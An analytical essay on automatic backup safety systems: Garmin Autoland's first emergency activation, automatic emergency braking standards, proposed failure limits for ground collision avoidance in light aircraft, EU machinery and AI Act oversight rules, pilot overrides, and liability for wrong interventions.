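Investigators study failures much more closely than interventions that end well, so less official information exists about the first emergency use of Garmin's Autoland. Garmin (2026) announced in October that more than 2,500 aircraft had the system. Walsh (2026), in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*, reports that it was first certified in May 2020 and is now available on more than 15 models. Nearly 250 aircraft were retrofitted with it. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, counts only one recorded activation in a real emergency, the King Air landing near Denver in December 2025.

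A loss of cabin pressure, rather than a button press or a lack of pilot input, started Autoland on the King Air. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, told AIN that the system engaged when the cabin altitude (the height at which the outside air would be as thin as the air in the cabin) exceeded its limit. According to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*, the system first takes the aircraft down to 15,000 feet, then begins the landing sequence if the pilots do not intervene.

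Low cabin pressure is a reasonable warning sign, because a pilot without oxygen at 23,000 feet can think clearly for only a few minutes. The monitor did not measure the pilots' condition, though. The option to cancel was meant to compensate for this, but these pilots left the system on.

There is good evidence that the pilots could have flown the aircraft. Another pilot told AIN that he heard one of them report the loss of pressure by radio, apparently through an oxygen mask. The pilots' association AOPA published an image of two people who had left the aircraft on their own, and fire officials said that nobody received medical treatment. The operator said the pilots had been ready to take over if Autoland malfunctioned.

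The pilots' reasons for leaving the system on are less certain, because only the operator has explained them, and it had an interest in defending the pilots. Of the reasons the operator gave, engineers could change only the system's "all-or-nothing" design. If pilots can't keep the automatic descent and navigation while taking back other tasks, they may accept more automation than they need.

The official statements do not confirm what caused the pressure loss. In CBS News' *Plane makes safe emergency landing in Colorado without a pilot's help*, the FAA says that the aircraft landed after the pilot lost communication with air traffic control, and that the agency is investigating. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) told AvBrief that it was collecting information to decide whether the event met its criteria for an investigation. The next day the aircraft flew to Oklahoma City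 at 11,000 feet, low enough not to need a pressurised cabin, which fits the operator's account but does not prove it.

The activation also affected people outside the aircraft. Niles, in *Autoland Crew ‘Consciously’ Let System Take Over (Updated With Operator Statement)*, traces the mistaken reports of "pilot incapacitation" to Autoland's own radio messages. The tower controller told another pilot that the King Air had no working radio, and later stopped landings without knowing when the airport would reopen. A flight instructor told CBS News that other flights had to stay out of the airspace for about an hour. A message that reported the loss of pressure instead of pilot incapacitation would have been more accurate and would still have given controllers a reason to clear the runway.

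This landing shows that Autoland can complete the whole sequence in a real emergency, in cloud and icing, with controllers who had no notice. One landing is weak evidence of reliability, because even a system that failed 19 times in 20 would have a 5 per cent chance of succeeding on its first attempt. Garmin's test flights are better evidence of how well it lands. The case also does not show that Autoland saved anyone, since two conscious pilots were on board.

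### A passenger lands without it

On 4 October 2024, a smaller King Air, a C90A, was flying at 20,000 feet from Nevada to California when its only pilot had a cardiac arrest. The passenger was his wife, according to ABC News' *Pilot's wife safely lands plane in California during medical emergency*. An airport director quoted in FLYING Magazine's *Pilots on Ground Coach Passenger in Landing King Air* said she had some knowledge of flying but no pilot's certificate. She tried to revive him, then radioed for help, and controllers told her how to navigate and operate the aircraft.

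The passenger landed at Bakersfield. The flight track in AIN's *Passenger Lands King Air C90 after Pilot Medical Issue* (2024) shows that the aircraft circled three times before lining up with the runway. It touched down safely, then ran onto the grass without damage to the aircraft or injury to the passenger. The pilot died. He was 78, and the autopsy found severe heart disease, according to *NTSB* (Wilder, 2026), a summary of the final investigation report.

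Garmin designed Autoland for this kind of emergency, but the passenger managed without it. The weather helped her. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* records a clear sky, visibility of 10 miles and a wind of only 8 knots. In the cloud and ice over Colorado, an untrained person would have had to fly by instruments, and radio instructions might not have been enough.

With Autoland, she could have pressed the button and kept trying to revive her husband while the aircraft flew itself, rather than having to choose between treating him and flying. He might still have died, because the flight to an airport would have taken time and his heart was badly diseased. It also might not have been possible to fit the system to the aircraft. King Air Magazine lists only the larger 200, 300 and 350 series among the King Airs that can receive it as a retrofit.

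One of the two flights had a pilot who could not fly and the other had a successful automatic landing, but no flight has yet had both. CBS News describes pilot incapacitation as rare but "nearly always fatal", without giving figures, and a passenger who lands safely is far more likely to make the news than one who does not. To estimate how many lives Autoland could save, researchers would need a record of every flight on which a lone pilot collapsed, including crashes with no survivors to explain what happened.

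## Who sets the criteria and who may override them

Several bodies help set most activation thresholds. A legislature may require protection from a danger in general terms. A regulator turns that requirement into tests, and a manufacturer picks the distance or time at which its product acts. For factory robots, an ISO committee chose the walking speed in the separation formula, but the employer decides where the robot stands. These bodies also decide how far the person at the controls can override the agent.

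### How a duty to brake becomes a distance

In 2021, the US Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to set minimum standards for crash avoidance in new cars. The law requires a car to warn the driver when a collision is imminent and to apply the brakes if the driver fails to, but it does not specify a speed, distance or time.

NHTSA set speed requirements for automatic emergency braking in May 2024, in a standard called FMVSS 127. As Harris, Cheatum and Brown explain in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026), cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph. They must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. The braking requirement starts at 6.2 mph, according to AftermarketNews' *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking*.

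The manufacturer still chooses the activation threshold, but the speeds limit the choice. At 62 mph, the car in the earlier example, which brakes at 6 m/s² after a 0.3 s delay, would have to act at least 72 m from a stationary vehicle to avoid hitting it. If its brakes achieved 8 m/s², it could wait until 56 m.

A car that needs 72 m to stop from 62 mph must start braking 2.6 seconds before it would reach a stationary vehicle. From 25 mph, it needs only 14 m, or 1.2 seconds. A driver 2.6 seconds away may still be planning to change lanes, which the monitor can't detect. Requiring cars to avoid collisions at higher speeds therefore tends to cause more nuisance activations, unless the brakes or sensors also improve. The president of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, predicted that the rule would endlessly frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive without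 really improving safety.

Carmakers had set themselves a much easier standard in 2016, when 20 of them agreed with NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) to fit automatic braking to nearly all their cars. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car could therefore pass even if it hit the test target at 15 mph in the 25 mph test. Many current systems perform far better, partly because IIHS made its own ratings stricter.

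NHTSA's 2024 federal standard also tests for unneeded braking. Cars drive over a steel plate in the road and between two parked vehicles, and the system fails if it adds 0.25 g or more to the driver's own braking. These tests cover two well-known causes of false activations, but they can't measure how often a car will brake unnecessarily over years of ordinary traffic.

The rule also bars carmakers from fitting a control whose only purpose is to disable emergency braking, except in police vehicles. A control with another purpose, such as a towing mode, may disable it as a side effect. The European Union does let drivers switch emergency braking off through a deliberate sequence of actions, but it must come back on the next time they start the car.

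### The state of the braking rule

The rule is in force, but carmakers do not yet have to comply. In November 2024, NHTSA made small corrections to the rule and rejected the carmakers' other requests (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, Federal Register, 2024). The Alliance asked a federal appeals court to review the rule in January 2025. The court suspended the case the next month at the new administration's request, and it was still suspended in April 2026, according to Harris and colleagues.

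On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The old dates stand until the agency issues a final rule, although its announcement is titled *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The public has 60 days from the proposal's publication to comment.

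NHTSA's reason for the delay is that the technology has improved less than it expected. In preliminary tests, cars from the 2025 model year had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the delay unnecessary in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). The group finds it especially puzzling because the same department is speeding up the introduction of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking (Perez, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, 2026).

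NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year, so a two-year delay could lead to several hundred more deaths, though fewer if carmakers comply early. That estimate does not determine how many unneeded activations drivers should accept in return. Two and a half years after choosing the standard, the agency has now asked for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking.

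### A proposed risk ratio for light aircraft

No binding rule sets equivalent limits for automatic ground collision avoidance in light aircraft. The FAA commissioned the certification plan by LeClair and colleagues, but the plan carries a notice that it is not FAA policy. The FAA's current rules for small aircraft let a company propose its own way of reaching a required level of safety. LeClair and colleagues expect each company to write a detailed design standard, which would become the test for its product. The manufacturer would therefore draft the criteria, and the regulator would decide whether to accept them.

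They begin with the risk ratio, which compares collisions with and without the system:

risk ratio = (not preventable + not prevented + caused) / collisions without the system.

The first group contains collisions outside the system's design, such as those with the landing gear down, when the system is intentionally inactive. In the second group, the system acts but fails to avoid the ground. In the third, it creates a danger where none existed. LeClair and colleagues invert the fraction in one description, but their formula has the risk with the system as the numerator.

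Suppose light aircraft would have 100 ground collisions in 100 million flight hours without the system and 25 with it: 20 that it could not have prevented, two that it failed to prevent and three that it caused. The risk ratio is 25/100, or 0.25. If the system caused 80 collisions instead of three, the ratio would be 1.02, and pilots as a group would be slightly safer without it, even though it still prevented 78 collisions.

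### The proposed failure limits

LeClair and colleagues also propose limits for each kind of failure:

| Failure | Limit per flight hour | Equivalent to one in |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance activation en route | 10⁻³ | 1,000 hours |
| Failure to avoid terrain | 10⁻³ | 1,000 hours |
| Erroneous activation that creates a risk of collision, near airports | 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 hours |
| Erroneous activation that creates a risk of collision, en route | 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours |

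They would allow up to one nuisance activation in ten hours for aircraft that fly continuously at low height over mountains.

The limits of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ come from FAA guidance on TCAS, where they apply to false alerts. A false alert causes harm only if the pilot follows it, whereas a false activation takes effect unless the pilot stops it, so the same limit allows more risk when applied to a backup agent. Allowing ten times as many dangerous activations near airports is also odd, because aircraft there fly low and have the least room to recover. LeClair and colleagues would reduce this risk by suppressing most activations during take-off and landing, but that would also remove some protection.

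The limit for failing to avoid terrain has a different problem, which is that a system could meet it without ever working. At one ground collision per million flight hours, an aircraft would almost never need rescuing in any 1,000 hours. In the TCAS guidance, the figure refers to how often the equipment may be unable to do its job. Elsewhere, LeClair and colleagues use 10⁻³ for the chance that a single recovery fails, which is a more useful measure. The newer software in the Tulsa simulations failed in about 15 of every 1,000 activations, so it would not have met a limit of 10⁻³ per recovery under those test conditions.

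They also propose that the system should avoid the ground more often than an average pilot would with the same time left. The earlier the system takes over, the more reliable it must be to meet this standard. Suppose it fails in 1 per cent of recoveries, and the pilot can't rescue the aircraft when it does. If it takes over when half of all pilots would crash, it reduces crashes from 5,000 to 100 in 10,000 such situations. If it takes over so early that only one pilot in 1,000 would crash, it increases them from ten to 100.

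Existing limits on autopilots are another obstacle. With one Garmin autopilot in a Piper Cherokee, the pilot must disengage it below 800 feet above the ground, or below 200 feet on an approach. A backup agent that works through this autopilot would need it most at these low altitudes. LeClair and colleagues note that manufacturers set such limits during certification and could add an exception for emergencies.

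### Causing a collision and failing to prevent one

The limits on induced risk, the danger that the system itself creates, are strict because the system could harm a pilot who would have been fine without it, for example by turning a safe aircraft towards a hill. If it fails to pull an aircraft out of a dive, the pilot was probably going to crash anyway. LeClair and colleagues therefore consider it acceptable for a system to save only some of the pilots in danger, as long as it doesn't endanger others. They add that the public does not tolerate flawed safety systems in civilian aircraft.

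The risk ratio counts every collision equally, whether the system caused it or failed to prevent it. A strict limit on induced risk can lead to more deaths. If one system prevents 80 collisions and causes five, and another prevents 50 and causes none, the first results in 25 fewer collisions overall. A regulator who insisted on the second would have to justify accepting 25 more collisions to avoid the five that the first causes.

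One possible answer is that the system's benefits and risks are spread differently among pilots. Suppose most of the 80 collisions it prevents involve pilots who fly low in bad weather, while the five it causes affect all pilots equally. A careful pilot might then be safer without the system, even though the fleet is safer with it. That pilot has a stronger objection if the system is compulsory than if each owner chooses whether to install it.

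A stricter limit on erroneous activations per flight hour also makes sense because the system can activate erroneously at any time, but can fail to prevent a collision only when the aircraft is in danger. In the example of 100 million flight hours, however, the apparently stricter limit would allow far more deaths. The en-route limit would allow 1,000 erroneous activations that create a risk of collision, and if pilots failed to correct 1 per cent of them, the system would cause ten crashes. If one recovery in 1,000 failed, those failures would lead to fewer than one crash.

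If pilots failed to correct about 8 per cent of those 1,000 activations, the system would cause as many collisions as it prevented. Meeting the limit therefore does not by itself show that the system improves safety. The limit of one dangerous activation in 100,000 hours is also close to the 2019 rate of all fatal accidents in US general aviation, 0.98 per 100,000 hours.

LeClair and colleagues require a manual disconnect that takes effect immediately, because pilots would need a reliable way to correct mistaken activations. A pilot can see on a clear day that there is no hill ahead, but in cloud has to check the instruments first, and may reject a correct recovery or accept a wrong one. After the pilot disconnected, a terrain warning would stay on for as long as the system detected a threat.

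### European rules for machines that learn

Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the manufacturer of a factory machine sets the limits of its safety functions, including the activation threshold, as part of the risk assessment. Neither operators nor the machine itself, even while it is learning, may change the settings in a way that could create a hazard. An employer may therefore adjust a protective field within the manufacturer's limits, but may not let a robot learn to come closer to people than those limits allow.

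An independent body must assess a safety component with "self-evolving" behaviour based on machine learning before the manufacturer can sell it. The makers of most other machines can assess their own products. The wording clearly covers a monitor that keeps learning in use, but it is less clear whether it covers a neural network that engineers train and then leave unchanged.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, which include many safety components. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those duties and moved machinery out of the Act's main regime. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, describes the Machinery Regulation as now the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine (*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026).

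| Requirements | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | January 2027 |
| AI Act duties for listed high-risk uses, such as safety components in electricity supply | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Equivalent AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission still has to write the requirements in the last row. Until European standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply. Engineers on standards committees may therefore make many of the detailed choices that legislators left open.

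The European Union also changed the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software meant only for convenience or efficiency does not. A manufacturer could try to avoid the rules by describing a protective stop as a way to save energy, but this would not necessarily work because the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people.

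Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026).

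This duty is better suited to software that recommends decisions than to a backup agent that has half a second to act. The person could still supervise the agent between activations by checking its record, then adjusting the agent or taking it out of service. A stop button also requires a state in which the system can safely stop, which a walking robot may not have.

The human oversight duty in Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to cars or aircraft, which have their own safety laws. When the Commission writes new aviation rules for AI safety components, it must take the Act's requirements into account. New requirements due by August 2028 will apply the oversight duty to machinery.

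### Final authority, hard limits and shifting authority

A Boeing spokesperson told Aviation Today in 2018 that the company's philosophy was "for the pilot to remain in full control" while escaping terrain or other aircraft. He also said that Boeing had found no customer interest in automatic ground collision avoidance and no economic or safety benefit from it, and that retraining pilots would be expensive. But the 737 MAX, already in service, had software that moved the stabiliser without the pilots' approval, so a company's stated philosophy is weak evidence of what its aircraft will do.

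Airbus builds hard limits into its modern airliners. When the flight computers are working normally, the pilot can't raise the nose far enough to stall the aircraft or bank it beyond a set angle. On Boeing's comparable airliners, a pilot can exceed such limits by applying more force to the controls. Supporters of hard limits argue that they let a pilot pull back fully in an emergency without judging how close the aircraft is to a stall. But the pilot may be unable to overrule a computer that has false data, as happened at first on Qantas flight 72.

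Hard limits restrict how an aircraft flies, but they don't stop a pilot from flying it into a mountain while it is under control. An Airbus source told Aviation Today that the company had looked into automatic ground collision avoidance but was not actively pursuing it. Billie Flynn, a Lockheed Martin test pilot who helped develop the fighter version, responded to such doubts by saying that the system doesn't take normal tasks away from the pilot, because it acts only once a conscious pilot would already have reacted.

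Don Bateman, a Honeywell engineer, wanted an automatic pull-up that pilots would eventually be unable to switch off. In AeroSafety World (2008), he told pilots who feared losing control that they could fly however they wanted, but "just don't do something stupid". He accepted that early versions would need a disable switch, and said that as long as it was necessary, some pilots would distrust the system, "and rightly so". Designers could remove the switch only after millions of hours and flights.

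His target was fewer than one unwanted activation in a million flights. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about three million flights with no unwanted activations, or more than eight years for an airline with 1,000 flights a day. The switch could also distort the evidence. If pilots turned the system off at airports where it often activated unnecessarily, the recorded rate of unwanted activations would be too low, and removing the switch would expose pilots to the activations they had avoided.

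Bateman's design also fits Inagaki's view that authority should shift with the time available, because it lets the crew act first. In August 2000, an Airbus A320 flew into the sea near Bahrain after neither pilot responded to about 11 seconds of "pull up" warnings. In Honeywell's computer re-creation, the automatic system waited six seconds after the warnings began and acted about four seconds before impact, so the pilots would have kept their authority for as long as they could reasonably be expected to use it.

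The time that passes without a response does not by itself show whether a person is fit to decide. A pilot who does nothing may be unconscious, confused or convinced that the warning is false. Shifting authority works best when the monitor has separate evidence of the person's condition, or when the recovery would do little harm if the person had been in control all along.

These positions also differ over several kinds of override. A designer can let pilots interrupt a recovery but limit how long they can leave the agent switched off, for example by turning it back on automatically. Some vehicles may not let people override the brakes at all. Vimal reports in *US regulator proposes ending manual brake rules for driverless vehicles* (2026) that NHTSA has proposed dropping the requirement for hand- or foot-operated brakes in vehicles built only to drive themselves.

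### Thresholds that users can adjust

An adjustable threshold gives users some control without requiring them to make a decision during an emergency. An F-16 pilot can choose smaller buffers for low flying, and some insulin pump users can set their own low-glucose limit. Such settings make sense when people differ in skill, health or tolerance for unneeded activations, and the designer can't know these differences in advance.

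However, the user may not bear all the consequences. Suppose emergency braking for a pedestrian prevents 1,000 times as much harm as an unneeded activation causes, but the driver's share of that benefit is only 10 times the harm from an unneeded activation. Under the cost rule, the car should brake when the probability of harm exceeds about 0.1 per cent. A purely self-interested driver would want it to wait until the probability reached 9 per cent. Regulators can set the highest permissible threshold and let drivers choose a lower one. They may also need to set a minimum, because unneeded braking endangers the people behind.

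### Overruling a competent adult

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a competent adult's own good is not a sufficient reason to coerce them. A lone pilot who enjoys flying low over empty desert and understands the risk could use this argument to object to a backup agent that can't be switched off.

Mill also argued that if a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, someone may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Most activations that save a life resemble this case. A pilot who has blacked out has not chosen to hit the ground, so the agent does what the pilot would want. But the monitor usually can't distinguish someone who is unaware of a danger from someone who accepts it. When there is time, it helps to let the person cancel the activation, as the defibrillator vest does. Otherwise, the person can decide in advance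 whether to use the agent.

The case for limiting the override is stronger when other people could be harmed. An airliner's captain is responsible for passengers who have not agreed to take extra risks. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew an A320 into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. An automatic pull-up system might have stopped him, but only if it had no disable switch in the cockpit, and without that switch a crew would have no quick way to stop a faulty system. Which design is safer depends on whether deliberate crashes and mistaken overrides are more common than dangerous false activations, and the answer may differ between an airliner and a single-seat aircraft.

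The lone pilot can also harm others, such as people on the ground or rescuers. These risks may justify an agent near a town but not over the desert, so they do not by themselves justify removing every override.

### Responsibility for a wrong intervention

When a backup agent acts wrongly, the person at the controls may have had the legal authority to stop it but too little time to do so. Inagaki and Sheridan's doubts about blaming such an operator apply here too. Having an override is a poor reason to hold someone responsible unless they could have recognised and corrected the mistake before the harm occurred.

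Manufacturers can nevertheless build the operator's response into their safety calculations. LeClair and colleagues initially class an erroneous activation as "major" instead of the more serious "hazardous", and rely on alerts and emergency procedures to keep it from becoming worse. Boeing made a similar assumption about pilots in its analysis of the 737 MAX. If a manufacturer relies on people to correct its system, it should have to show that ordinary users can do so in realistic conditions. Otherwise, it can obtain a more lenient safety requirement by assuming users will respond quickly, then blame them when they don't.

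Responsibility can extend beyond the manufacturer and the user. AftermarketNews reports that NHTSA expects repair shops and companies that modify cars not to take the braking system out of compliance with the standard. A garage that left a camera misaligned could therefore share responsibility for a later crash. An employer that orders staff to leave a system on despite repeated reports that it activates dangerously should also answer for that decision.

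A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects without proof of negligence. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. An injured person still faces the question of what counts as a defect. A broken sensor is clearly a defect, but a threshold that causes some unnecessary braking to prevent more crashes may be a reasonable design.

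Liability can also affect where manufacturers set the threshold. If a car brakes for no reason and another car hits it, the injured people can point to something the system did. If the car fails to brake and crashes, the driver usually gets much of the blame. A manufacturer that expects to pay mainly for unneeded activations has a reason to make the system act late, even if an earlier threshold would prevent more injuries. A rule that requires cars to avoid collisions gives manufacturers a reason to make the system act earlier.

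Investigators need records to work out who was responsible. The Machinery Regulation requires machines with self-evolving safety software to be able to record data about their safety decisions, and this data must be kept for a year. National authorities can request it to check whether the machine complies with the law. An injured worker who wants to know why the machine did not stop has no equivalent right under this provision and may have to go to court to obtain the same data.
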